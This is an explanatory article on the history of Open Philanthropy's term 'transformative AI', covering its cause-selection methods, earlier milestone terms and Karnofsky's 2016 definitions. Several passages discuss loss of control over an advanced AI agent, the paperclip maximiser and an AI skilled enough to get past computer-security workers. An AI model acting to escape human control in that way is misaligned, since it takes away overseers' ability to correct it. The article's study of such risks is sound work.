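# How Open Philanthropy came to define transformative AI by its consequences

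## Open Philanthropy and the terms it inherited for advanced AI

Transformative artificial intelligence (transformative AI) is possible future AI that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, writing on behalf of Open Philanthropy, the American grantmaker he then led. Open Philanthropy was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. Several terms for very capable AI were already in use, but it created its own, in good part because of how its staff chose what to fund.

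### The funder and its people

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. According to Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence behind them for donors with little time for research. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana, set up Good Ventures in 2011 and meant to give away their fortune within their lifetimes. That year the two organisations began a joint project called GiveWell Labs. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, they wanted to know what someone with millions or even billions of dollars should fund to do the most good. GiveWell kept to proven global health programmes, while GiveWell Labs staff could look into any cause anywhere.

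In 2014 GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project. "Open" referred both to its willingness to consider many causes and to its unusual transparency. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), staff at that time published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert. Without that habit, this private funder's working definition of advanced AI might well have stayed in an internal memo.

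The Open Philanthropy Project was still part of GiveWell when Karnofsky wrote his 2016 post, and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). It dropped the word "Project" in late 2019. On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving because it no longer worked mainly for one couple's foundation, Good Ventures. It had directed over $100 million from other donors in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 up to the announcement (Coefficient Giving 2025). The older name is the right one for everything it published on transformative AI between 2015 and 2022. In those years Good Ventures was by far its main client, so the staff had few other donors to persuade when they wanted to act on a judgement that most outsiders did not share.

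Karnofsky was Open Philanthropy's chief executive and later co-chief executive. Alexander Berger (2024), in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, credited Karnofsky with changing his own mind about global catastrophic risks and persuading the organisation to give them much more weight, while its grants grew from single-digit millions of dollars a year to many hundreds of millions. He has since joined the AI company Anthropic, according to *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile on the website of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

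Luke Muehlhauser joined Open Philanthropy in 2015 as a research analyst. According to his staff profile, Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser*, he had been executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced AI. For the 2016 post, he reviewed the surveys of expert opinion on AI and the record of past forecasts. Daniel Dewey contributed the post's overview of recent progress in machine learning.

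Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson did much of the later work of forecasting transformative AI. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* lists Cotra as a Senior Program Officer and Davidson as a Senior Research Fellow. Cotra now works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

### How the staff chose causes

Karnofsky and his colleagues held that the choice of cause was the most important decision a philanthropist makes. Donors often choose a cause they have a personal connection to, but Karnofsky and his colleagues compared causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* presents these criteria as rough proxies for cost-effectiveness, which nobody can measure directly across fields as different as malaria and zoning law.

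A problem's importance depends on how many individuals it affects, how deeply, and how much good a major success would do. Labour mobility was an early example. A person who moves from a poor country to a rich one may earn several times as much. In *Potential U.S. Policy Focus Areas*, a post from the GiveWell Labs years, Karnofsky cited academic estimates that enough additional migration could create value of around half of world GDP. He tried to count the likely effect of an achievable policy change as well as the size of the problem, so a vast problem with no promising remedy could still rank low in importance.

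Neglectedness is how little attention and money a problem gets from others. Cancer causes about eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but gets roughly a hundred times as much research funding, over $80 billion a year compared with $800 million. Tuberculosis research gets about a twelfth as much money per death as cancer research, so an extra dollar is likely to go further there.

Tractability is the prospect that a funder's money will lead to real progress. Karnofsky's best example was criminal justice reform in the United States. The humanitarian argument for it was old, but there was a new political opportunity because incarceration was at a historic high while crime was falling, state budgets were under strain, and conservatives had begun to take an interest in imprisoning fewer people.

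Few causes did well on all three criteria. Karnofsky found that those with the highest stakes tended to score poorly or at least ambiguously on the other two, and he classed them as "ambitious longshots". He still saw reason to take up at least one. He argued that judgements about tractability and crowding might be very unreliable, in which case the size of the stakes could be what a funder knows best. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, reports that it gives significantly more weight to importance than it did a decade ago, and somewhat less to tractability, which proved hard to judge even a few years ahead.

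Open Philanthropy investigated causes in stages. In a "shallow" investigation, staff interviewed experts and read background material to learn what the problem was, what anyone could do about it and who was already working on it. A promising cause then got a medium-depth study, with a literature review, a draft strategy and sometimes a few exploratory grants. The organisation committed to a field for several years and hired someone to run the programme only after this second stage.

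The other principle was hits-based giving, meaning a readiness to fund work that will probably fail if the benefit of success would be large enough. It relies on expected value, the sum of each outcome's size multiplied by its probability. Suppose there are two grants of $1 million. The first will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths, while the second has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The second has an expected value of 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths prevented, the same as the first. In its 2016 essay on the subject, Open Philanthropy treated the two as equally good, and it was prepared to back projects more than 90% likely to fail.

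The contraceptive pill was one of its historical models. According to one historian, the philanthropist Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early research on the pill, when the subject was controversial enough to keep other funders away. One such success could make up for many failures. The example may reflect survivorship bias, since successful grants are more likely to be written about than failed ones, and the essay acknowledged this in a note.

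Hits-based giving also changes what counts as a sufficient reason to make a grant. The 2016 essay rejected strong evidence, a high probability of success, and deference to expert opinion as general requirements for funding. It accepted that staff would sometimes look overconfident and underinformed to outsiders, and would run some real risk of being so. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version, is a little more cautious. Because staff suspect that their estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, they now treat uncertainty as a practical reason to prefer the safer of two grants, even when the riskier one looks better on paper.

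For any new cause, the staff wanted to know the size of the largest plausible outcome, which could be worth planning for even if it was improbable. They needed words to describe that outcome for AI.

### Three terms already in use

Superintelligence was the most ambitious of the existing terms. In his book of that name, the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied it to any intellect whose cognitive performance is far above that of human beings in "virtually all domains of interest". The definition compares a system with people on both the level and the breadth of its abilities. It excludes a chess program that no human can beat, because the program excels in only one domain, and a machine that merely equals a competent person at everything, because it is not far enough ahead.

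Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, requires a lower level of ability. The term has no authoritative definition, and Karnofsky used the one Wikipedia carried in 2016, which was the intelligence of a hypothetical machine that could carry out "any intellectual task that a human being can". This definition requires breadth but leaves open how well the machine must do each task and which human being is the standard. If the machine must do whatever any person can do, it must match the best mathematician at mathematics and the best translator at translation, a standard no individual human would meet. Open Philanthropy's own later glossary defines AGI as one or more programs that can perform "virtually any cognitive task as well as any human". This definition allows some exceptions, lets several programs qualify together, and states how well they must perform. Two people forecasting AGI under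 these different definitions could give different dates even if they agreed about the technology.

High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, is the term that Vincent Müller and Bostrom used in a 2014 survey of AI researchers for a system able to do the work of most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents by what year they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of such a system, so they needed a description to which people could attach a date. The definition is still somewhat ambiguous. A typical human cannot perform surgery or fly an airliner, so a literal reading makes the test far too easy for skilled professions; presumably the respondents were meant to think of a typical member of each profession. "Most professions" could also mean either most of the occupations on a list or those that employ most of the workforce.

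All three terms are defined by comparison with humans, but they do not quite form an ascending series from HLMI to AGI to superintelligence. AGI covers only intellectual tasks, and many jobs involve lifting, driving, cooking or nursing. A program with no body might perform every intellectual task but still be unable to do most human jobs, and so be AGI without being HLMI.

### What a system is, what it can do, and what follows from it

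An AI milestone is a level of AI whose arrival people try to forecast or prepare for. People can define one by the system's nature, its capabilities or its consequences, and the distinction between these is central to the history of the term "transformative AI."

James Watt's steam engine illustrates the difference. An engineer in the 1770s could describe its nature by saying that it condensed steam in a separate vessel, which he could confirm by opening the machine. He could describe its capability by how much water it raised from a mine per bushel of coal, which he could measure in a day's trial. In principle, he could describe its consequence, a century of factories and railways in which steam power had a large part. But nobody could establish that at the time, because it also depended on the price of coal, ironmaking, law and what thousands of other people chose to build.

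Karnofsky set aside questions about AI's nature, such as whether a machine is conscious, has emotions or works at all like a brain, because he thought they had little to do with AI's potential impact on the world. The definitions of superintelligence, AGI and HLMI all describe capability, although the words "intellect" and "intelligence" make the terms sound like names for a kind of mind.

Karnofsky's own definition was based on AI's consequences, which it compared to those of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In the agricultural (or Neolithic) revolution, which began around ten thousand years ago or somewhat earlier, hunter-gatherers took up farming and settled in permanent communities. In the industrial revolution, which started in Britain in the eighteenth century, machines and fossil fuels replaced much human and animal labour, and economic output began a long rise that continues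 today. Karnofsky regarded both as fundamental and permanent changes in the nature of civilisation, driven largely by new technologies and ideas.

An AI system's effect on the world doesn't always match its general capability. A system that did most jobs as well as a typical worker but cost ten times as much to run would count as HLMI, yet employers would have little reason to use it. A system nowhere near AGI might also change the world if it were extraordinarily good at one important branch of science, even if it were useless at most jobs.

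Writers, including Open Philanthropy's own staff, often mix definitions based on capability with definitions based on consequences. The introduction to Open Philanthropy's list of key writings describes transformative AI as systems that might equal or exceed human intelligence "and dramatically alter the course of human civilization". If the "and" means that a system must meet both conditions, this description excludes narrow scientific systems, which the 2016 definition was written to include.

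### The documents, 2015 to 2022

The same list supplies most of the chronology. Open Philanthropy warns there that the writings do not represent an institutional view on AI, that no such view exists, and that its staff often disagree. The main documents are:

- **2015:** *Cause Report: Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the staff's shallow investigation of the field, made while they were deciding whether to prioritise it.
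- **May 2016:** Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, with the definition of transformative AI.
- **2020:** *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* by Joe Carlsmith, another of the funder's researchers, and Cotra's *Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors*.
- **2021:** Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* and *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, and Karnofsky's "Most important century" essays on his blog, *Cold Takes*.
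- **2022:** Cotra's update of her 2020 forecast, and her *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*.

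## What the funding decision required, and why human-level milestones fell short

By early 2016 Karnofsky and his colleagues had to decide whether the risks of advanced AI deserved more of their time than other causes. Open Philanthropy had plenty of money but few staff to find good uses for it, so staff time was the larger constraint. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a companion to the post that introduced transformative AI, Karnofsky called the priority a larger "bet" than he was placing on any other focus area that year. He was committing senior staff time without knowing whether the staff would find large grants to make, and he planned a formal review after about a year.

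Under the plan in Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Daniel Dewey would work on AI full time, and Karnofsky and his colleague Nick Beckstead would each spend a significant part of their time on it. The staff expected to recommend at least $10 million of grants in each of the other major focus areas, which included criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and biosecurity.

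AI took a lot of staff time because it offered few "shovel-ready" grants, which staff could investigate and recommend quickly. By default, Karnofsky preferred causes with many such grants. In AI, staff first had to get to know the field. They had requested 35 conversations with researchers they did not already know well and had held 25, and Karnofsky thought it could be a long time before they recommended large sums. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, told an audience the following year that AI was taking a lot of senior staff time.

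A forecast of AI could help Open Philanthropy judge how large the outcome might be and whether it might come soon enough to matter, but not whether other funders were neglecting the problem. Karnofsky regarded twenty years as urgent by a philanthropist's standards, since funders often do the most good by supporting the slow growth of a field. If he had thought the chance of transformative AI within twenty years was negligible, he would still have made AI a focus area, but he would have given it a lower priority in 2016. Transformative AI was therefore a decision-relevant milestone, meaning that learning its likely date or probability would change what the decision-maker did.

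The twenty-year period also mattered for tractability, his biggest reservation. He had long suspected that AI would look so different by the time it became dangerous that technical work done today would be useless. That argument was weaker if the technology might arrive within twenty years.

### Karnofsky's objections in 2012

Karnofsky had known the case for worrying about AI since 2007, but for years he declined to act on it. He traced this history later in 2016 in an Open Philanthropy essay, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, he met people who introduced him to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He accepted that extremely powerful AI was possible and might not share human values. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the Institute's arguments,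 and he inferred that the experts had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to publish. In 2010 he wrote on the GiveWell blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, but that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors.

Karnofsky gave his full reasons in 2012. As he understood the Institute's scenario, somebody would build a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way, which would reshape the world to maximise its utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes. On this view, the urgent task was to design a "Friendly" utility function, reasonably compatible with what humans want. The Institute called such a machine an AGI, though that description is closer to Bostrom's superintelligence than to the definition of AGI that Karnofsky later took from Wikipedia.

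One of Karnofsky's three main objections in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* was that a supposedly Friendly machine would itself be extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, because its makers would be risking everything on a complex theory they had never tested by experiment.

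He also accused the Institute of neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky thought that advanced AI would probably work like Google Maps, as nearly all software did, and that such a tool would be much safer than an agent.

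His remaining objection mattered most for the later history of transformative AI. The Institute's scenario assumed a sudden jump from existing software to a machine better than people at everything. Yet specialised programs already outperformed people in a growing number of domains. He argued that such programs might change the world beyond recognition before anyone built an AGI, which would make any theory developed beforehand for controlling the AGI obsolete. He compared some of the Institute's work to trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use.

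Karnofsky therefore declined to recommend the Institute, though he still considered reducing risks to human survival a fairly promising cause. He also rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation when the stakes were so high. Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, had read a draft. He replied that Karnofsky's complaints were generally either correct or ones the Institute had not yet answered clearly in writing. Three years later the two were working together on the same question at Open Philanthropy.

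### How he changed his mind

After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked on AI professionally. He began to suspect that most researchers had no concrete reasons for dismissing the risks and were either uninterested or afraid of looking unserious. In January 2014 he and his colleagues began a shallow investigation to find out whether this was true.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out the same year. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, because its message was very similar to what the Institute had been arguing without much success. Instead, the book attracted a lot of favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", the difficulty of giving a powerful system objectives that match human values. Karnofsky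 read the published criticisms and found them unconvincing. None of the AI researchers he read used his distinction between tools and agents, so he became less sure that it explained the experts' silence. Progress in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, also made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks to humanity, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Open Philanthropy had paused its investigation until then. Karnofsky concluded afterwards that the hidden counterarguments did not exist, because no academic field had taken responsibility for studying these risks. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, the Open Philanthropy Project named risks from artificial intelligence a priority cause in March 2015.

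This still did not settle how much time the cause deserved. Elon Musk had just given $10 million for research on the subject, and Karnofsky worried that the events that had persuaded him might have persuaded other funders too. During 2015 he and his colleagues co-funded the grant programme that Musk's gift had started, hired Dewey to survey who was working in the field, and came to think that advanced AI might arrive sooner than they had thought.

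Karnofsky wrote this account after making the decision, so it may be tidier than the events were. It mostly explains why he stopped treating the experts' silence as evidence against the risks. He did not retract his 2012 point that specialised AI might transform the world first. At the time, that point had counted against funding work on AGI, but it could also support a broader view of which AI systems a funder should prepare for.

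### The shallow investigation of August 2015

GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) used Müller and Bostrom's term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). It cited surveys in which many researchers thought such a system might arrive within 10 to 40 years.

A human-level milestone suited the risk they described at greatest length, the loss of control over an advanced agent. In one of Bostrom's simplified examples, a factory AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible turns first the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. To do anything like this, an AI would have to be good at many things, such as strategic planning, cybersecurity and influencing people. It would also have to be an agent, choosing actions by their expected consequences. A system that could do most human professions would at least have that range of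 skills.

However, the staff listed this need for breadth among their main uncertainties. A narrower AI might only read scientific papers and propose further experiments, without being any good at strategy or persuasion. It might still change the world, and the risks, before anyone built a fully general system, so anyone who waited for HLMI might miss the change that mattered. Karnofsky's 2012 objection thus reappeared in a paper written to help a funder choose what to investigate next.

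Several of the other dangers did not depend on HLMI. Governments could use machine learning to search vast amounts of surveillance data. AI might make cyberattacks more dangerous or take over much of the planning of military operations. A country that expected its rival to gain such a system might become less willing to rely on nuclear deterrence. Dario Amodei, a researcher at the Chinese company Baidu who advised Open Philanthropy, thought the military danger might be among the most serious and least studied. The staff thought dangers of this kind could be as important as loss of control, and left open which was greater.

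They also wanted safety research to be a mature field years before advanced AI arrived, and they explicitly included advanced narrow AI in that. But HLMI was the only milestone for which they had a name and survey forecasts of when it would arrive.

### Muehlhauser's adjustable milestone

Two months later Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, examined what the staff should try to forecast. He was mostly interested in what machines could do, because their risks and benefits depend much more on their capabilities than on how they work inside. He also thought capabilities were easier to predict than designs. For example, it is easier to forecast how much computation a given sum will buy in twenty years than which kind of chip will perform it, because buyers want the computation and care much less about the chip.

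He then gave HLMI four measurable parameters. The machine had to perform at least as well as the median-skilled person paid to do the job in 95% of the occupations listed by the United States Bureau of Labor Statistics. For each occupation, it could have at most six months of training and cost at most 10,000 times as much as the person. This removed much of the vagueness in Müller and Bostrom's wording by replacing "most professions" with a share of a published list and the "typical human" with the median worker in each occupation.

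Muehlhauser noted that people with other concerns should choose other values. His two examples were both in the version he first published (Muehlhauser 2015), seven months before Karnofsky defined transformative AI.

| What the reader has to decide about | Occupations the machine must cover | Standard it must reach | Training allowed | Cost allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI in general (HLMI) | 95% of listed occupations | Median-skilled worker | Up to 6 months | Up to 10,000 times the human cost |
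| The job market | 70% of occupations | Median-skilled worker | 12 months | The human cost |
| Loss of control | A chosen few, such as AI research, computer security, negotiation and intelligence analysis | 90th-percentile worker in each | 1 month | Any cost |

He did not argue for each number, but most of the changes are easy to understand. Suppose an accountant costs $50,000 a year. A machine that did the same job for $500 million a year could meet the HLMI standard, but no firm would replace the accountant with it. Someone planning unemployment benefits therefore needs to know when machines will cost about as much as people. The planner can also accept a lower share of occupations, since replacing workers in 70% of them would already be an enormous upheaval.

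A high price is much less of a safeguard against loss of control, because one wealthy laboratory might still build a single dangerous system. Skill in particular fields matters far more. A machine no better than the median security worker might not get past the best ones, but a machine that could get past them would be dangerous even if it couldn't cook or drive.

These milestones could be reached at very different times. A system might learn AI research, computer security, negotiation and intelligence analysis to the 90th percentile within a month, but be able to do few other jobs. It would pass the test for loss of control but fail the other two. A cheap system that does median work in 80% of occupations after nine months of training would pass only the job-market test. Forecasts of "human-level AI" that leave out such details are therefore hard to combine. Muehlhauser made this complaint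 about existing surveys, whose respondents might have been predicting radically different things.

Even with more precise parameters, the definition had another problem, because abilities do not all improve at the same rate. If the official list had 800 occupations, a machine would need to master 760 to count as HLMI, and the date would depend on the last few it mastered. By then it would probably be vastly better than people at many of the others. Muehlhauser expected AI to "woosh" past most milestones of this type, unless the abilities most useful for improving AI were the last to reach the human level. A funder who wanted several years' warning could not rely on such a milestone, because AI might already be superhuman at much of the important work before reaching it.

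None of Muehlhauser's three milestones quite fit Open Philanthropy's funding decision. The job-market milestone was the least useful to Karnofsky because he expected automation's effects on jobs to be relatively gradual and less neglected. The loss-of-control milestone left out surveillance, weapons, and AI that helped scientists invent something dangerous. Muehlhauser could have added occupations such as biologist or weapons engineer, but he would have had to know in advance which kinds of work would be decisive.

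### Why Karnofsky chose impact

Karnofsky's first criterion for choosing a cause was importance, so he asked how many people a development in AI would affect and how deeply. Because he was following hits-based giving, he looked for the most extreme scenario, even an unlikely one. In his work on American policy, the most ambitious successes were worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He thought AI might call for an even larger scale, so he asked which developments in history had mattered most and whether anything in AI could compare. He expected the answer to be no for most causes but thought it might be yes for AI, and he took the agricultural and industrial revolutions as his standard.

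This approach also fit how the organisation thought about the other largest risks it considered. In 2014, Berger's *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* described risks bad enough to change humanity's very long-term trajectory. That description sets a threshold of harm but leaves the cause open, so it can cover pandemics, wars and AI.

Karnofsky's second reason was that AI could have an enormous effect by many routes, and several of them did not require a copy of all or even most of the functions of the human brain. Broadly capable systems might outperform people in a wide range of jobs. Others might speed up one important branch of science and be poor at everything else. A simple calculation shows how much this matters to a forecast. Let H be the arrival of HLMI within twenty years, and T a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution, brought about by AI in the same period.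 Then

P(T) = P(H) × P(T given H) + P(not H) × P(T given not H).

Suppose, for illustration, that HLMI has an 8% chance of arriving, that it would have a 75% chance of bringing about the transition in time, and that without it narrower systems would have a 3% chance of doing so. The total chance of the transition is then 0.08 × 0.75 + 0.92 × 0.03, or about 8.8%. Nearly a third of that comes from cases in which HLMI never arrives. A survey about HLMI provides only the 8%, so the funder still has to estimate the other two probabilities. Anyone forecasting the transition directly has to take those judgements into account, though they are no easier to make.

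The wider definition has a drawback, because each additional route to transformative AI raises its probability and so strengthens the case for spending staff time on AI. That is reasonable if the additional scenarios are as important as the original ones. Karnofsky required them to have an equally large effect on the world, but they need not carry the same dangers. He included narrower systems partly because their risks and benefits might differ from those of superintelligence and still deserve attention.

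In the companion post he acknowledged that the idea of a globally catastrophic accident made sense only for some kinds of transformative AI. A program that designs new materials might transform industry without being able to escape human control. The danger might instead be that terrorists or an authoritarian government would misuse what it had helped to invent. The probability of transformative AI is therefore too high to use on its own when deciding whether to fund research on preventing accidents. A funder also needs to know how likely the system is to be the kind that can cause such an accident.

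Karnofsky's remaining reason was that a milestone about impact avoided the question of machine consciousness. In an online discussion of *Superintelligence*, some critics had attacked the idea of conscious machines driven by negative emotions. Open Philanthropy's staff agreed with Russell that these critics had missed the best argument, which is that an AI could do harm by faithfully pursuing a badly specified objective. An AI built to make paperclips, for example, would be just as dangerous whether or not it was conscious.

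### How large a break this was

The 2016 definition was more practical and relied less on a vague idea of intelligence than the Wikipedia definition of AGI or Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which was based on cognitive performance. The contrast with HLMI is much weaker. Müller and Bostrom had already defined HLMI by the jobs a machine could do, and Muehlhauser had turned it into a standard that someone could in principle test, with no reference to how the machine thinks.

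Karnofsky gave up the idea that matching humans was the event to watch for. The $500 million accountant matches people without changing the economy, while the AI that only reads scientific papers might do the reverse. He still used some comparisons with humans. His more detailed definition kept a threshold based on jobs and wages, and he consulted a survey about HLMI when he estimated dates, though he put much more weight on detailed discussions with his technical advisers.

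Karnofsky could instead have kept a capability milestone and adjusted its parameters in the way Muehlhauser had shown. That would have been better for a funder concerned with a single danger, because such a funder could have tested each new system against a list of relevant skills. In May 2016, though, Open Philanthropy's staff were considering both accidents and misuse, did not know what form the technology would take, and preferred to support work that would be useful in a variety of scenarios. The main thing these scenarios had in common was the size of AI's effect. But nobody can test a system's effect on civilisation in advance, so Karnofsky needed to say in more detail what kinds of AI he had in mind.

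## The 2016 definition and how to apply it

Karnofsky defined transformative AI twice in his post of 6 May 2016. He began with a one-sentence sketch, then gave a longer definition containing three descriptions of AI that would probably fit the sketch. He wrote the longer version to help readers imagine how they might later judge whether transformative AI had arrived. He still called it "far from precise" and expected people to use their own judgement when applying it.

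He called transformative AI "our term". No earlier use is known, although the two words are so common that they may well have appeared together before. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) collects four definitions from other writers, and his is the oldest.

### Definition #1, phrase by phrase

AI meets Definition #1 if it "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". "AI" can mean one system or many, so a hundred programs could meet the definition together even if none would do so alone. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no consensus that any single invention had ever brought about a change of this size. Clusters of technologies, together with other changes in society, seem to have done so. AI may itself be such a cluster, with separate techniques for language,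 vision and robotics.

To "precipitate" a transition, AI has to set it off. AI need not be the only cause, and people may do much of the work that follows. But the transition must happen, so a system that could change the world does not meet Definition #1 if it sits unused in a laboratory.

Definition #1 covers bad transitions as well as good ones. An AI that wiped out humanity would meet it, just as one that ended poverty would. Agriculture is one of Karnofsky's two standards, although he later guessed on his blog, Cold Takes, that the quality of life fell noticeably when people took up farming, and that more of them probably came to live under strict hierarchies or in slavery.

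Definition #1 also sets the size of the change but not its speed. Farming took thousands of years to spread, while historians usually date Britain's industrial revolution to about 1760–1830. Karnofsky thought AI might transform the economy quickly, but a slow transition would also meet the definition.

The vaguest words in the definition are "comparable to". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone complained that it was unclear what a change comparable to the industrial revolution would be. Karnofsky had already admitted that the definition left a lot of room for judgement, which is why he added Definition #2. Open Philanthropy's forecasters later used a number instead, a roughly tenfold increase in economic growth.

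### The three descriptions in Definition #2

AI meets Definition #2 if it fits at least one of three descriptions, which concern research, ordinary work, and AI-based technologies.

The research description covers AI that could do everything human scientists would have to do to develop some other technology. That technology must eventually be widely credited as the main driver of a transition as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. For example, AI might work out how to build cheap fusion reactors, and historians might later regard fusion as the main cause of such a transition.

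The AI must be able to do this research "unaided by humans". Karnofsky wanted to clearly distinguish the systems he was describing from the AI tools scientists already used in 2016. Without this condition, a program that had only sorted a fusion researcher's data might qualify. The condition concerns only what the AI could do, so human scientists may still take part. Karnofsky thought that people and AI might make faster progress together than AI would alone.

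This is hard to check. If a laboratory employs both people and AI, somebody has to work out whether the AI would have succeeded without the people. It is also unclear which activities are functions of a scientist. A chemist reads papers, forms hypotheses and designs experiments, but may either mix the reagents or leave that to a technician. If mixing reagents counts, the AI needs a robotic laboratory to qualify.

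The work description covers AI that could perform the tasks that make up most of the world's full-time jobs or account for more than half of the world's wages. Here too the AI must be able to work unaided. A program that lets an accountant work twice as fast does not meet this condition, however many accountants use it.

AI can meet the definition by passing either the jobs threshold or the wages threshold, and the two can give very different results. For example, a world might have 100 full-time workers, of whom 60 are farm labourers earning $2,000 a year and 40 are office workers earning $20,000. Total wages would be $920,000. AI that could do all the farm work would pass the jobs threshold, since it would cover 60% of the jobs, but those jobs account for only 13% of wages. AI that could replace 25 of the office workers would pass the wages threshold, covering 54% of wages but only 25%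 of jobs.

Karnofsky's wording leaves some doubt about whether the AI has to do whole jobs. Suppose an AI could do 60% of the tasks in every job but none of the rest. It could do most of the world's work, measured by time, but every job would still need a person. This AI might qualify because the definition refers to "tasks", but the word "unaided" suggests that Karnofsky had whole jobs in mind.

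He fixed the list of jobs as it stood in 2016. If the list were kept up to date, the threshold could keep moving away, because people whose tasks a machine takes over tend to move into work that machines can't yet do. Most people in 1800 worked on the land. Machines now do much of that work, but they have never been able to do most of the jobs that people held at any one time since then. Someone who revised the list every year would have seen little progress towards the threshold in two centuries of enormous economic change. The disadvantage of a fixed list is that anyone applying the test in 2036 will have to find out what people did for a living in 2016 and what share of wages each kind of work earned.

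The AI must also cost about as much as employing people. Karnofsky wrote only that the costs should be "in the same range", so it is unclear whether a machine that cost three times as much as a human would qualify. He also didn't say whether to compare the AI's cost with wages before or after competition from AI has pushed them down. The cost condition applies only to the work description. An AI scientist could cost far more than a human one and still be worth the money if it made an important enough discovery.

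Karnofsky expected AI that fitted the work description to be enough to cause a major economic transformation. He also thought AI with such broad abilities would probably be far better than people in some fields, and so would likely fit one of the other descriptions too.

The description of AI-based technologies covers surveillance, autonomous weapons and anything else that relies centrally on AI, provided that it becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of the transition. Drones that choose their own targets belong here. A fusion reactor designed by AI belongs under research, because the reactor itself need not contain any AI. The description gives no level of ability or price that anyone could test beforehand. It largely repeats Definition #1 but adds the requirement that the AI-based technology be the most significant driver.

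### How the definitions fit together

The structure of Definition #2 is simple. Let R, W and A stand for the descriptions of research, work and AI-based technologies. Then

Definition #2 = R or W or A.

Karnofsky pointed out that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought that anything meeting Definition #2 would "quite likely" meet Definition #1.

The exceptions come mainly from W. AI may be able to do most jobs for about what it costs to employ people, but if nobody uses it, there is no transition. R allows fewer exceptions, because the new technology must go on to drive a transition. But the AI only has to be capable of the research, and human scientists might finish it first. A allows hardly any, because it requires the technology to be the main driver of an actual transition.

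There are also exceptions in the other direction. AI might set off a transition by helping scientists do work that neither they nor the AI could do alone. It might also set off a transition driven mainly by some other technology.

Karnofsky used Definition #2 for comparisons and predictions where more detail helped. His forecasts are therefore partly about what AI will be able to do, although people usually remember the term as one about consequences. *Transformative AI*, a wiki entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, contrasts the term with AGI and superintelligence because it refers to AI's effects rather than to specific capabilities. That is right for Definition #1, but the description of work in Definition #2 specifies a capability and a limit on its price.

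Karnofsky thought that any system covered by the older terms HLMI, AGI or superintelligence would probably be able to do most of the jobs people had in 2016, and so would usually qualify as transformative AI. In a footnote on the original Open Philanthropy page, he gave the exception of a system too expensive to compete with human workers. He considered this discrepancy fairly minor because computing has generally become cheaper quite quickly.

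How minor the exception is depends on the starting price. If a system's cost halves every two years, a system that starts at 100 times the cost of a human worker would take about 13 years to become competitive. One that starts at 10,000 times the human cost, the most Muehlhauser allowed in his version of HLMI, would take about 27 years. Karnofsky was asking about the next twenty years, so the exception could decide whether the milestone fell within that period.

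An AGI with no body might be another exception, since it could be unable to do most of the jobs people held in 2016. It would still qualify if the work it could do accounted for more than half of the world's wages.

### Five invented cases

The differences between the two definitions are easier to see in particular cases. The verdicts below assume that each case ends with the events described.

| Case | Definition #1 | Definition #2 |
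|---|---|---|
| **Banned workers.** AI and robots can do 60% of 2016 jobs at human cost. Almost every government bans them, and life goes on much as before. | No | Yes |
| **Expensive workers.** AI can do 80% of 2016 jobs but costs 100 times as much as people. Hardly anyone buys it. | No | No |
| **The chemist.** AI reads the chemical literature and designs experiments, which people carry out. Chemistry advances by a century in ten years, and the new materials change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. | Yes | Probably not |
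| **Assistants.** AI makes most workers twenty times as productive, but always needs a person to direct it. The effect on the world economy is as large as that of the industrial revolution. | Yes | Yes |
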